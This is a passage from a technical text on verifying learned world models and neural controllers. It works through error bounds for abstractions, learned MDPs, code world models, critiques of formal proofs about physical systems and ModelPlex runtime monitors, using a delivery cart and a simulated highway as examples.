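No smaller general bound is possible. Bian and Abate show this with two states, one that never changes and one that moves to a labelled state with probability ε at each step, like a parked cart whose brake might slip at any moment. After k steps, the probability of having reached the labelled state is 0 from the first state and 1 − (1 − ε)^k from the second.

For a particular pair of models, however, the bound can be far too high. Suppose one cart picks the left or right corridor at random on its first step and enters it on the second, while another makes the random choice on the second step itself. Everything an observer can record has the same probability for both. But after one step, the first cart's corridor is fixed and the second's isn't, so their states match only if ε is at least 0.5. The formula then allows a difference of 0.75 after two steps, although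 the true difference is 0.

Bian and Abate also calculate an error in full for a weather model with continuous humidity. They divide the humidity into 1,000 bands, which gives 2,000 abstract states. The abstraction gives a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive days of rain in the next three, and the exact probability is 0.365845. They state an error limit of 0.003, although their theorem appears to give only 0.006 for this grid. The actual error was about 0.0004, well below both limits.

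The formula is also pessimistic because it assumes that once the models disagree, they never match again. Suppose they disagree with probability 0.01 per step, but the policy always brings them back together within ten steps, as a speed controller might after a small slip. They can then be apart at step 100 only if they disagreed during the last ten steps, which has probability at most 0.1, whereas the formula gives 0.63. This improvement applies to questions about where the cart is at a given moment, but not to whether it ever collides, because a collision that the abstraction lacks could happen during any period when the models are apart.

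Disagreement probability also penalizes small, steady errors heavily. The cart's network predicts distance with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Suppose the true distribution has the same shape but its centre is a hundredth of a millimetre away. If the predicted and true positions must be exactly equal to match, that offset alone gives a per-step error of 0.00008, the most the second step allows. An offset this small can't matter to anyone near the cart, so measuring it as a distance makes more sense.

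### Distances that stretch or shrink

Let x_t be the network's state after t steps and y_t the real cart's, under the same policy. The gap between them changes for two reasons. The network, running with the policy, may carry two nearby states further apart or closer together. It also makes a fresh error at each step. Suppose that one step multiplies the gap between any two states by at most L, the *stretching factor*, and that the fresh error is at most e. Then

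gap after the next step ≤ L · (gap now) + e.

Starting from a gap of zero, the limits after one, two and three steps are e, e + Le and e + Le + L²e. After T steps the sum is

e · (L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or eT if L = 1. With e = 0.01 m and T = 50 (five seconds of driving), the result depends almost entirely on L:

| Stretching factor L | Limit on the drift after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m |
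| 1.1 | 11.6 m |

The last figure is longer than the corridor. When L is below 1, the drift never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 m for L = 0.9. Haesaert and colleagues derive this limit for two noisy models disturbed by the same random events.

The factor L can come from either the network or the environment, as long as e limits the error along the runs of the other. Taking L from the network is convenient because a verifier can bound it from the weights, whereas the environment's factor is unknown. With L from the network, e has to limit the error at the states the real cart visits.

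For some policies no finite L exists. If the cart brakes fully below 1.5 m and coasts above it, one of two carts a millimetre apart can brake while the other coasts, and a tenth of a second later their speeds differ by 0.2 m/s. Halving the distance between the carts doesn't reduce that difference. An over-approximation handles such a policy better because it includes both actions in the cell that contains the switch.

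The formula is exact for a system with one variable that always stretches gaps by the same factor, if all the errors point the same way. With more variables, a single L can exaggerate badly. Take a coasting cart, and measure gaps by the largest difference in any one variable, as in the coverage bound. Two carts that differ by 1 cm in position and 1 cm/s in speed can differ by 1.1 cm in position a tenth of a second later. So L is 1.1, and with errors of 0.01 in both variables the formula gives 11.6 m after 50 steps. But coasting doesn't magnify speed differences at all. If the engineer tracks the two variables separately, the speed gap grows by 0.01 m/s per step to 0.5 m/s, and the position gap reaches

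50 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) ≈ 1.7 m.

This is still large for a ten-metre corridor, but it is a seventh of the first answer and relies on the same assumptions about the network's error.

### Absorbing the drift with a margin

An engineer can allow for a known drift by extending the "collision" label outwards from the wall, as with the conformal bound. If the drift is at most 0.1 m, the label has to cover every cell within 0.1 m of the wall, and for 0.5 m it has to cover five bands of cells. For 11.6 m it covers the whole corridor, so no policy passes.

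Goals, by contrast, have to shrink. The label "parked" requires a speed below 0.1 m/s. If the speed may drift by 0.1 m/s, no abstract state is far enough inside that region, so the abstraction can't be used to prove that the real cart ever parks.

The engineer can instead widen the network's predictions before building the abstraction, as described earlier. This method needs no stretching factor and can take advantage of parts of the corridor that stretch gaps less than others. However, the engineer has to rebuild the abstraction whenever the error limit changes, whereas using a margin only requires relabeling cells and rerunning the checker.

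Real errors are often a mixture of small inaccuracies at every step and an occasional large one, such as a skid. The two tolerances of Haesaert and colleagues fit this case. Their theorem gives, for a run of N transitions,

P(real run is safe) ≥ P(abstract run is safe with margin ε) − (1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1)).

The exponent is N + 1 because the starting states may also fail to match. Suppose the cart's drift stays within 0.1 m except when it skids, which happens with probability at most 0.00005 per step. If the checker still returns 0.001 after the engineer extends the wall's label by 10 cm, the real collision probability over 100 steps is at most 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006, which meets the 1 per cent requirement.

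The same method handles the tails of a Gaussian. Cutting off everything beyond four standard deviations removes a probability of about 0.00006 per step for each variable. The remaining noise is bounded, and a verifier can sometimes prove that no collision is possible under it. Over 100 steps, the removed tails add about 0.006 per variable to the error bound.

Haesaert and colleagues tried their method on a model of an office with two heated rooms. Their abstraction omits the random disturbances and the outdoor temperature. It matches the real rooms as long as the temperatures differ by at most 0.16 degrees, so to keep both real rooms between 20.5 and 21 degrees, the controller has to keep the abstract ones between 20.66 and 20.84. The match can break with probability up to 0.073 at each step, so the guaranteed probability of an unbroken match is below a half over ten steps and practically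 zero over 200. In a simulated run of 200 steps, the match broke four times, while the theory allows for about 15 breaks. Each time, the researchers reset the abstract state and continued. The rooms' temperatures tend to settle, so a break did little lasting harm, but the 200-step formula doesn't account for this.

### Discounting and the simulation lemma

Many theorems about learned models use a discount factor γ instead of a time limit. A collision at step k then counts as γ^k instead of 1. This is equivalent to assuming that each run ends for some unrelated reason with probability 1 − γ at every step, so with γ = 0.99 it ends after 100 steps on average.

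Let D be the largest difference between the discounted collision probabilities of two matching states. After one transition the states still match with probability at least 1 − ε, and then the difference is at most D. Otherwise it is at most 1. The transition also multiplies everything by γ, so

D ≤ γ(ε + (1 − ε)D) ≤ γε + γD.

Solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

For the cart's total error of 0.00011 and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.011, almost the same as the 100-step figure.

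This bound is a special case of the *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma while studying how an agent can learn an unknown environment efficiently. The general lemma bounds the error in the discounted total reward. If each step earns between 0 and 1, that total can reach 1/(1 − γ), so a wrong transition can change it by more and the bound becomes γε/(1 − γ)². Errors in the predicted rewards add a further term.

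Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof assumes the models can lose a further ε of their overlap at every step, even after no overlap is left. In the derivation above, this happens when the factor 1 − ε disappears. Keeping it gives

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The two formulas hardly differ when ε is small compared with 1 − γ. But for ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the usual one gives 1.98, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1, while the sharper one gives 0.66. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is the best possible, again with a two-state example in which one model leaks and the other doesn't.

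Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound of the form γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the average error over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. The bound therefore also applies to an average over those states. For a single starting state, it can be as large as the average bound divided by that state's share of visits. If the cart spends 1 per cent of its steps at the dock, the bound for runs that start there can be 100 times larger than the average.

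A discounted guarantee also gives little weight to late failures. A cart that is certain to crash at step 500 has a discounted collision probability of only 0.007 when γ = 0.99. To bound the probability of a collision in the first T steps, the engineer has to divide the discounted probability by γ^T, because every collision in that period has a weight of at least γ^T. For 100 steps, this multiplies the discounted probability by 2.7.

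The lemma also has an exact form, which appears in lecture slides by Jamieson. It equates the difference in value between two models with a discounted sum over the steps of a run. Each term is the gap between the average values of the next state under the two transition rules. An error therefore matters only to the extent that it confuses states with different prospects. The same accounting works for a fixed number of steps without discounting, and it can rescue the cart's guarantee. Suppose that far from the wall, even a wrong next state has a collision probability of at most 0.01 in the abstraction, and that real runs spend at most 20 of their 100 steps near the wall. The disagreements then add at most

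80 × 0.00011 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.00011 × 1 ≈ 0.0023,

and the total is 0.0033 instead of 0.012. The checker has already computed the collision probabilities this needs, but the limit of 20 steps is a claim about the real cart and needs its own evidence.

### No time limit

Without a time limit or a discount, the bounds on disagreement guarantee nothing. Suppose the cart is parked on a gentle slope above the wall. In the abstraction it stays there forever, but in reality the brake slips with probability 0.00001 at each step, and the cart then rolls into the wall. The probability of an eventual collision is 0 in the abstraction and 1 in reality. The brake holds for 100,000 steps on average, which is less than three hours, and a smaller slip probability would only delay the collision. Spork and colleagues give an example with three states that match each other to within any chosen ε above zero,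 although their probabilities of eventually reaching a goal are 0, ½ and 1.

The trouble comes from matching a state that can never reach the wall with one that can. Spork and colleagues therefore consider models in which a separate label marks exactly those states from which the target is unreachable. Matching states must have the same labels, so this rules out the slope example. For such models, they state a bound that follows from work by Haesaert and others:

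difference in eventual probability ≤ ε · (expected number of steps until the run reaches the target or a state with that label).

The expected number of steps can come from either model, so the checker can compute it on the abstraction. If the abstract cart takes 60 steps on average to either collide or lock itself in place, the cart's total error of 0.00011 per step adds at most 0.0066 to the collision probability. If the probability of an eventual collision is 0.001 in the abstraction, it is at most 0.0076 in the real environment, with no time limit.

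Spork and colleagues also show that this bound is tight, as in the earlier slow cart example. The learned chain's per-step error is 0.0005 and a run lasts 500 steps on average, so the bound is 0.25. That equals the actual error in the eventual collision probability (0.25 instead of 0.5). The earlier formula for learned chains gave a limit of 0.5.

This requires assuming that a cart labeled "locked" can never again reach the wall, on the real floor as well as in the abstraction. A mechanical wheel lock might justify that assumption, but a brake that can slip doesn't.

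Contraction is another way to drop the time limit. If L is 0.9 and the error added at each step never exceeds 1 cm, the drift stays below 10 cm forever, so a 10 cm margin protects the cart as long as both limits hold in the worst case. If the errors are Gaussian, however narrow the distribution, one will almost certainly be large enough to exceed any fixed margin eventually.

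## Learning a checkable model directly from the environment

An engineer can also skip the neural world model by training a finite model directly on recordings of the environment and measuring its error against the environment itself. This leaves one error to bound instead of two. Delgrange and colleagues developed such a method, the *VAE-MDP*, in the same work as the bound on average errors described earlier. The name combines "variational autoencoder", a type of network that compresses data, with "Markov decision process".

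This approach still uses neural networks, including one for the state mapping and one that stores the transition probabilities. But the model they define has finitely many states, so a checker can go through all of them.

### A model made of bits

The method starts from a policy that someone has already trained. The engineer runs it in the environment, records the transitions and uses them to train four parts together:

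- an *encoder*, which turns each real state into a short string of bits;
- a *decoder*, which tries to rebuild the state from the bits, so that the encoder has to keep useful information;
- a transition function, which gives a probability for every possible next string, given the current string and action;
- a *distilled policy*, which imitates the original policy but receives only the bits.

For the cart-pole, Delgrange and colleagues used nine bits, which give 512 abstract states. Some of the bits hold the labels, which the encoder copies instead of learning. If the delivery cart also had nine bits, three could record "collision", "parked" and "end of run", and training would determine what the other six mean.

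The VAE-MDP predicts each bit separately, which can produce impossible states. Suppose the cart's next state is either "parked" or "collision", each with probability 0.5. Predicting the two bits separately gives a 0.25 probability that the cart is both parked and crashed, and another 0.25 that it is neither. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) give a similar example and correct the problem by predicting the bits in sequence, each one given those before it. Their method, the *WAE-MDP*, also trains up to ten times faster and avoids the VAE-MDP's tendency to give every state the same string unless the engineer adjusted the training carefully.

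### The transition loss

The *transition loss*, L, is the model's average per-step error, measured as a probability of disagreement with the environment. Each state that the distilled policy visits in the environment has two distributions over the next string, one from the environment (passed through the encoder) and one from the model. The error at that state is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of strings. L is the average of this error over all visits.

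The *failure value* is the probability of failure, discounted by γ per step. By the discounted bound from the previous section, the failure values in the environment and the model differ, on average over the same visits, by at most

γL/(1 − γ).

Nobody can calculate L directly from recordings, because each visit shows only one next state, not the whole distribution. Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on L. For each recorded step, they take the probability the model gave to the string that came next and subtract it from 1, then average the results over all steps.

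About 33,400 steps bring the sampling error below 0.01 with 99.5 per cent confidence, the error and confidence settings used for the VAE-MDP. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose standard form requires independent samples, so the steps should come from separate runs or widely spaced moments.

The bound also has four conditions:

- It covers the distilled policy, not the original one, and only on average over the states that the distilled policy visits.
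- The environment must be *ergodic*, which means that it keeps returning to the same states, in long-run proportions that don't depend on the start. A task with episodes qualifies if each episode ends in a reset, as when someone carries the cart back to its dock. A cart whose brakes wear out for good does not.
- A state and its string must have the same labels. Copying the labels ensures this, but the encoder copies wrong labels too, such as a "no collision" from the badly placed distance sensor.
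- Failures are discounted, so late ones count for little.

### What the published losses guarantee

Delgrange and colleagues model-checked WAE-MDPs for five standard control problems, with γ = 0.99. In cart-pole, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle before the episode ends. In the other four, it means the episode ends without the agent reaching the goal, landing safely or settling in a safe region.

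| Problem | Abstract states | Failure value in the model | Transition loss | Limit on the difference in failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.400 | 39.6 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0 | 0.382 | 37.9 |
| Acrobot (two-link arm) | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.649 | 64.3 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.131 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.540 | 53.4 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the published losses multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99. Failure values always lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can't differ by more than 1. The theorem is correct, but with these losses its limit of 39.6 allows the cart-pole to have any failure value in the environment. Lobel and Parr's sharper formula gives 0.975, which is hardly better, and its derivation assumes that the loss is a limit for every state and not just an average.

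To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01, the loss would have to be about 0.0001, nearly 4,000 times smaller than the cart-pole's. The other option is to keep the loss and shorten the horizon, which averages 1/(1 − γ) steps. With the cart-pole's loss of 0.40, the limit falls below 1 only if γ is below 0.714, so the bound is informative only for horizons of up to three or four steps. That is less than a tenth of a second in the standard cart-pole simulator, which runs at 50 steps per second. For the lunar lander, the longest such horizon is between eight and nine steps.

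The guarantee is even weaker for a run from the initial state. The table gives failure values for that state, but the limits are averages over all visits, and the limit for a single state can be far larger, as in the earlier dock example.

Discounting also makes the model's own figures hard to interpret. An Acrobot episode fails only when time runs out before the arm reaches its goal. With the usual limit of 500 steps, such a failure is discounted to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a failure value of 0.0022 would mean that one episode in three fails. The probability in the model may be lower, because the bits don't record elapsed time and the model can end an episode early.

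### Does the estimate exaggerate?

Delgrange and colleagues did not expect a loss of zero, because a finite set of strings is always coarser than a continuous state. They also note that their estimate is sensitive to how widely the model spreads its predictions, so the true loss will often be lower than the estimate.

Whether it is lower depends on the environment. Suppose that the cart skids at random on one step in 100, and that the model predicts exactly this. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is

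1 − (0.99² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.02,

which gives a limit of about 2 on the difference in failure value. In an environment with this much randomness, the estimate can't come anywhere near 0.0001, however good the model is.

But if each state and action always lead to the same next state, the estimate equals the true loss. The crawling cart from earlier stays in its 10 cm cell on about 85 per cent of steps and leaves it on 15 per cent. A model with these probabilities is off by 0.15 when the cart stays and by 0.85 when it leaves, so the loss and the estimate are both 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.26. The standard cart-pole simulator is deterministic apart from its resets, so very little of the 0.40 can come from the estimate overstating the loss.

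A better defence is that the bound is pessimistic. A model can mispredict the step on which the cart leaves a cell and still correctly predict whether it hits the wall. The WAE-MDP results give some evidence for this. Delgrange and colleagues compared the discounted reward computed on each model with the average reward in the environment, and the two differed by 0.04 for the lunar lander and 3.7 for the cart-pole. If these figures use the reward scale that the theory requires, the total can lie anywhere between −50 and 50, so the agreement is fairly close. This makes the models empirically faithful on rewards, but it does not bound their failure probabilities.

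In practice, Delgrange and colleagues use the losses mainly to compare models, and choose one with a low loss and good performance in the environment. Performance matters because a very coarse model can have a low loss. Suppose the cart always coasts towards the wall from ten metres away and hits it after 100 steps. A model with a single "driving" state that moves to "collision" with probability 0.01 has a loss of only about 0.02, a twentieth of the cart-pole's. But a distilled policy whose only input is "driving" has no information about when to brake.

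### Later theorems and changing policies

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that predict the outcome of a segment of behaviour, such as driving to the next junction, instead of a single step. It proves that training yields an exact bisimulation over such segments if the networks are expressive enough and training reaches the global optimum of its objective. An engineer with a trained model doesn't know how far it is from that optimum, and the theorem gives no error bound for a model that doesn't reach it.

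Other work deals with changes of policy, which can make the encoder itself inadequate. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues describe two states that share one code. With one choice of numbers, the agent reaches state A in 99 per cent of episodes and state B in 1 per cent. The current policy almost always takes an action that is worth the same in both, so merging them does little harm. A second action earns 2 in A but loses 200 in B. A policy that receives only the shared code has to treat A and B alike, and always taking the second action earns

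0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02

on average. The data give the encoder little reason to separate A from B, because the old policy rarely tried the second action in B. In a small maze built on this pattern, the standard method PPO merged the two states and earned about 4.8. The *Deep SPI* algorithm kept them apart and earned about 8.

Under their theorem on safe improvement, a small enough change of policy improves the real reward if the improvement the model predicts exceeds an error term. That term grows with the average episode length. With 100-step episodes and γ = 0.99, it is at least 20,000 times the transition loss, multiplied by a constant that depends on how sharply rewards and transitions vary between codes. If that constant is 1, even a loss of 0.0001 makes the error term at least 2. The theorem gives a good reason to reduce the loss during training, but it could not certify any update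 with losses like those in the table.

Delgrange's 2026 proposal would recalibrate the error estimate during learning and use the current estimate to limit how far ahead the agent may plan. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a new policy or direct the agent to collect more data. For example, if an operator accepts a total error of 0.01, a loss of 0.0001 allows plans of up to 100 steps. If new forklift traffic raises the loss to 0.002, the limit drops to five steps.

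The proposal is a research agenda and has no experiments yet. One obstacle is that precise estimates take a long time. At ten steps a second, the delivery cart needs about 56 minutes to record 33,400 steps, which determine the loss only to within 0.01. Reducing the sampling error to 0.0001 by the same method takes 10,000 times as many steps, or more than a year of driving, and the forklift routes would probably change again in that time. Recalibration at this speed could detect that a model has become much worse but could not maintain a guarantee of 0.01 over 100 steps.

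### World models written as programs

A world model can also be an ordinary program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to translate a game's rules and some sample games into Python code, which a planner then runs to look ahead. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this approach increasingly prominent and says it allows formal verification and exact reproducibility because the code, not the language model, predicts the transitions.

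If the checker examines the same program that the planner runs, the first step is unnecessary because there is no network to approximate. That means there are no loose bounds and no disagreement rate between the model and its abstraction. But probabilistic model checkers don't normally accept Python, and translating the program would bring back a version of the first step. Delgrange suggests that the language model write its programs in PRISM, a modelling language that such checkers accept directly.

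The second step remains, and the usual test for it is weak. Developers typically accept a program once it reproduces every transition in a sample of random games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what this test can miss. For tic-tac-toe, a program that passed the test also matched the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states, apart from a difference in finished games that can't affect play. This complete comparison required the true rules as code, which are never available for a real corridor.

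The next experiment used a chess-like game on a 5 by 5 board, with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 turns. The rule decides only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, 40 random games all miss it with probability

(1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36.

When Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the instructions, 9 of 20 generated programs passed the test, and in all nine cases the rule had not come up in the sample. To isolate the effect of the missing rule, he also wrote a version by hand that lacked only this rule. It agreed with the true game in at least 98 per cent of the states the planner visited, but a planner using it scored 0.404 per game against one with the true rules, compared with 0.495 when both had the true rules.

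Showing the language models more examples didn't solve the problem. They encoded the rules stated in words but did not infer the missing rule from sample transitions. Changing who played the test games was more effective. In another game, designed to expose the weakness, a program that wrongly inferred hidden information passed 2,000 random games but failed when one of them was replaced with a game played by a trusted planner. Recording the cart's calibration runs under the policy that needs the certificate applies the same remedy.

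The word "verified" can also mean less here than it does in model checking. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it runs on a set of test states without breaking its declared consistency rules, sometimes after a second language model has reviewed it. In three small simulated worlds, the accepted programs were correct in all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted one step at a time made at least one error in every run. But when a weak language model wrote the programs, they all passed the check, although none handled every case correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check doesn't prove that a program matches the true dynamics. In their view, code moves the gap between model and environment into the specification and perception, which has to turn raw observations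 into the program's variables.

For the delivery cart, the program could be two lines long. Every tenth of a second, one line reduces the distance by a tenth of the speed, and the other reduces the speed by 0.2 m/s under full braking. The program doesn't round states to cells or add prediction noise, and its errors don't grow from step to step as long as the real brakes match the program. With the heavy load from earlier, full braking reduces the speed by only 0.12 m/s per step, so the program is wrong at every step of full braking.

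## Guarantees that hold only if the environment behaves as modelled

The cart's two-line program is simple enough to prove safe by hand, but the loaded cart would still hit the wall even if the proof were correct. Critics of formal verification have argued since the 1980s that every proof about a physical system has this weakness.

### The sceptical argument

The argument goes as follows:

1. A proof establishes a statement about formal objects, which behave entirely according to written rules.
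2. The environment is not a formal object. People find out how it behaves by observing it.
3. A proof about a formal object therefore applies to the environment only if the two match in the relevant respects.
4. No proof can establish the match. An engineer can write a formal theory of how the brakes and sensors relate to the model, but that theory is one more formal object, and whether it matches the environment is again an open question.

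So no proof can guarantee, by itself, what a physical system will do.

Brian Cantwell Smith made this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), using a false alarm from October 1960 as his example. The radar station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm, because the specification did not allow for the moon.

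The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). On an abstract machine, an instruction to add two numbers gives the right sum by definition. Whether a physical computer does the same is an empirical question. Fetzer concluded that, even in theory, a proof cannot guarantee how a running program will perform. Ten computer scientists replied in the same journal that he was attacking a parody of their field. The logician Jon Barwise treated the gap between model and reality as a general feature of applied mathematics, where a theorem is about the model and a separate argument is needed to show that the model fits.

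The argument seems correct, but it applies equally to a processor and a corridor floor, and people have much better evidence that the processor behaves as modelled. Nobody built the floor to follow the cart's model, whereas the processor's designers built it to follow a written specification, and its manufacturer tests chips against it.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies the argument to proposals for proving AI systems safe. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain software failures. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software. Even with perfect software, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail.

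Dickson also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Finally, he argues that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. The cart has this problem too, since a mechanic might fit cheaper brake pads after the proof is finished.

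A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals are often for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine won't make them, but no simulation of a body. This narrower guarantee is much easier to support, but it doesn't cover harmful sequences missing from the list.

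### The case for a conditional guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, is the best-known argument for such proofs. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

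Anyone who describes a guarantee as holding "relative to the world model" accepts most of the sceptical argument. The defence is that people making decisions need good reasons, not certainty. A proof comes with a list of assumptions that outsiders can inspect, test and reject, whereas a policy that has only passed its tests depends on assumptions that nobody has written down.

A short calculation shows how much such a guarantee is worth. Let A be the event that the environment behaves as modelled throughout a run. Then

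P(collision) ≤ P(collision | A) + P(not A).

Suppose the proof limits the first term to 0.001 and the operator thinks the assumptions fail in 1 per cent of runs. The total is then 0.011, and nearly all of it comes from runs where the assumptions fail.

In a fenced corridor, the operator can estimate P(not A) from records of spills, loads and brake faults. There are no comparable records for whether a new virus will harm people or a chatbot's answer will mislead somebody, and no complete list of what could go wrong. The two sides disagree mainly about these open settings. Dickson thinks strong guarantees there are out of reach in the near term. A defender can accept most of his points and still expect AI to make the modelling much better, or think powerful AI makes the attempt necessary.

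In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell a drug without them. Tegmark is one of Dalrymple's co-authors, but this comparison supports a weaker demand than proof. A drug's safety figures are statistical bounds from trials on samples of people, and they apply to patients like those in the trial. The talk also describes a neural network that learned to add. Tegmark's group extracted a Python program from it and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Because the program only does arithmetic, they didn't also have to show that a model matched a real environment.

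Some of the dispute is about wording. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dickson expects cars and drones to become safer partly through proofs that they generate on board about approximate models of their surroundings. Both sides could therefore accept a guarantee that states its condition explicitly, along with a check that the condition holds.

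### Deriving a monitor from a proved model

*ModelPlex*, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, produces such a check automatically. It starts from a model that someone has already proved safe. The model has one part for the controller and one for the physics, and each part may leave choices open. The method then works like this:

1. Take two successive sensor readings, one from before a step and one from after it.
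2. Ask whether the model has *any* run that leads from the first reading to the second. If it does, the proof covers this step.
3. Answering that question from scratch during a drive would take too long. Before deployment, a theorem prover therefore turns it into a formula of ordinary arithmetic, and proves that whenever the formula is true, such a run exists.
4. During the drive, a small program, the *monitor*, puts the readings into the formula. If the result is false, it switches to a backup controller.

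In step 2, the monitor checks the second condition for simulation one move at a time instead of for all possible moves. If every move passes and the readings are correct, the real run is also a run of the model, so it is safe.

For the cart, suppose the model lets the controller brake at any time, but lets it coast for another tenth of a second only if it could still stop afterwards:

d − 0.1v > v²/4.

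The derived check on commands always accepts "brake" but accepts "coast" only when this inequality holds. If a neural policy outputs "coast" at 0.34 m and 1 m/s, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.25, so the monitor rejects the command before the cart acts, and the backup applies the brake.

The check on the physics can only take place afterwards. If the model assumes that full braking takes at least 2 m/s off the speed every second, then a tenth of a second of braking from speed v has to satisfy

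v′ ≤ v − 0.2 and d′ ≥ d − 0.1v + 0.01,

as long as v is at least 0.2 m/s.

### Alarms that come too late

When braking, the loaded cart from earlier slows by only 1.2 m/s every second. At 1 m/s, it needs 42 cm to stop, but the proved controller may wait until it is between 25 and 35 cm from the wall before braking. After the first tenth of a second of braking, the speed is 0.88 m/s instead of the predicted 0.80, so the check fails and the monitor correctly raises the alarm. By then the cart is 16 to 26 cm from the wall and needs another 32 cm to stop, so no command can prevent the crash. It hits the wall at between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s.

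Detecting a violation therefore helps only if the backup still works in the real environment. An independent second brake could save the cart if the two brakes together slowed it by at least 2.5 m/s every second, but safety would then depend on an assumption about the second brake. Mitsch and Platzer also derive a monitor that checks one step ahead and rejects commands that would be unsafe if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount. That amount is also an assumption, though usually a weaker one than assuming the model is exact.

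The engineer can also provoke violations early. If the cart taps its brakes once at eight metres, the monitor will detect the load while the cart still has plenty of room to stop. The tap tests the brakes only on that patch of floor, so it can't reveal oil near the wall.

Some violations never raise an alarm. The badly placed distance sensor from earlier makes every reading too high by the same amount, so the difference between two readings is correct and every step passes the physics check. Even the collision passes, because the wall stops the cart, slowing it by more than the required 0.2 m/s.

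### A proved model and a simulated highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used ModelPlex on a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. Their model has two cars. The other car may choose any acceleration within fixed limits at any time. If the controlled car is behind, it is safe to start when

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

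Here x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the controlled car, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the car ahead never brakes harder than B. If the inequality holds and both cars brake now, the controlled car stops behind the other even in the worst case. Prebet and colleagues proved that if the cars in the model start in any state that satisfies the inequality, they never collide, however long the model runs.

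Suppose the controlled car brakes at b = 5 m/s² and the model assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than B = 8 m/s². If both are travelling at 30 m/s, they need a gap of about 34 m. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, its deceleration exceeds B. The controlled car needs 90 m to stop, so by the time the monitor detects the violation, the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking.

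The derived formula was used in three ways. A monitor replaces each command that the formula rejects with one from a backup controller. A shield removes unsafe actions from the network's options, so the network takes its highest-ranked safe action. A verifier can search before deployment for any input on which the network would give a command that the formula rejects.

The first network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs, even without protection. Verification then took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs with unsafe commands. By sampling runs, Prebet and colleagues found 538 actual crashes. The simulated runs had missed the problem because the simulator's other cars follow a model designed for studying traffic jams, and they rarely brake. Making the other cars brake more often changed the results greatly. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash, with the average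 reward in brackets.

| Other cars | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 0% (17.63) | 0% (16.72) | 0% (17.63) |
| Brake more often | 99.6% (5.44) | 0% (16.47) | 0% (16.47) |

The monitor and the shield worked in both settings because the proof already covered hard braking, which shows how a cautious model can add to testing.

A second, smaller network, trained with cars that brake, also had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Prebet and colleagues then sampled crashes and checked whether braking would have prevented them. According to the proof, braking should have prevented all of them, but 181 crashes remained with the default cars and 40 with the braking cars.

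The cause was the simulator's arithmetic, which moves each car in short time steps and treats its speed as constant during each step. The cart's two-line program does the same. From 1 m/s, it gives a stopping distance of 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.30 m, while steady braking in continuous time takes 0.25 m. A cart that starts to brake 0.27 m from the wall therefore crashes in the program but stops in time in the continuous model. In the highway simulator, some crashes happened only with certain time step lengths.

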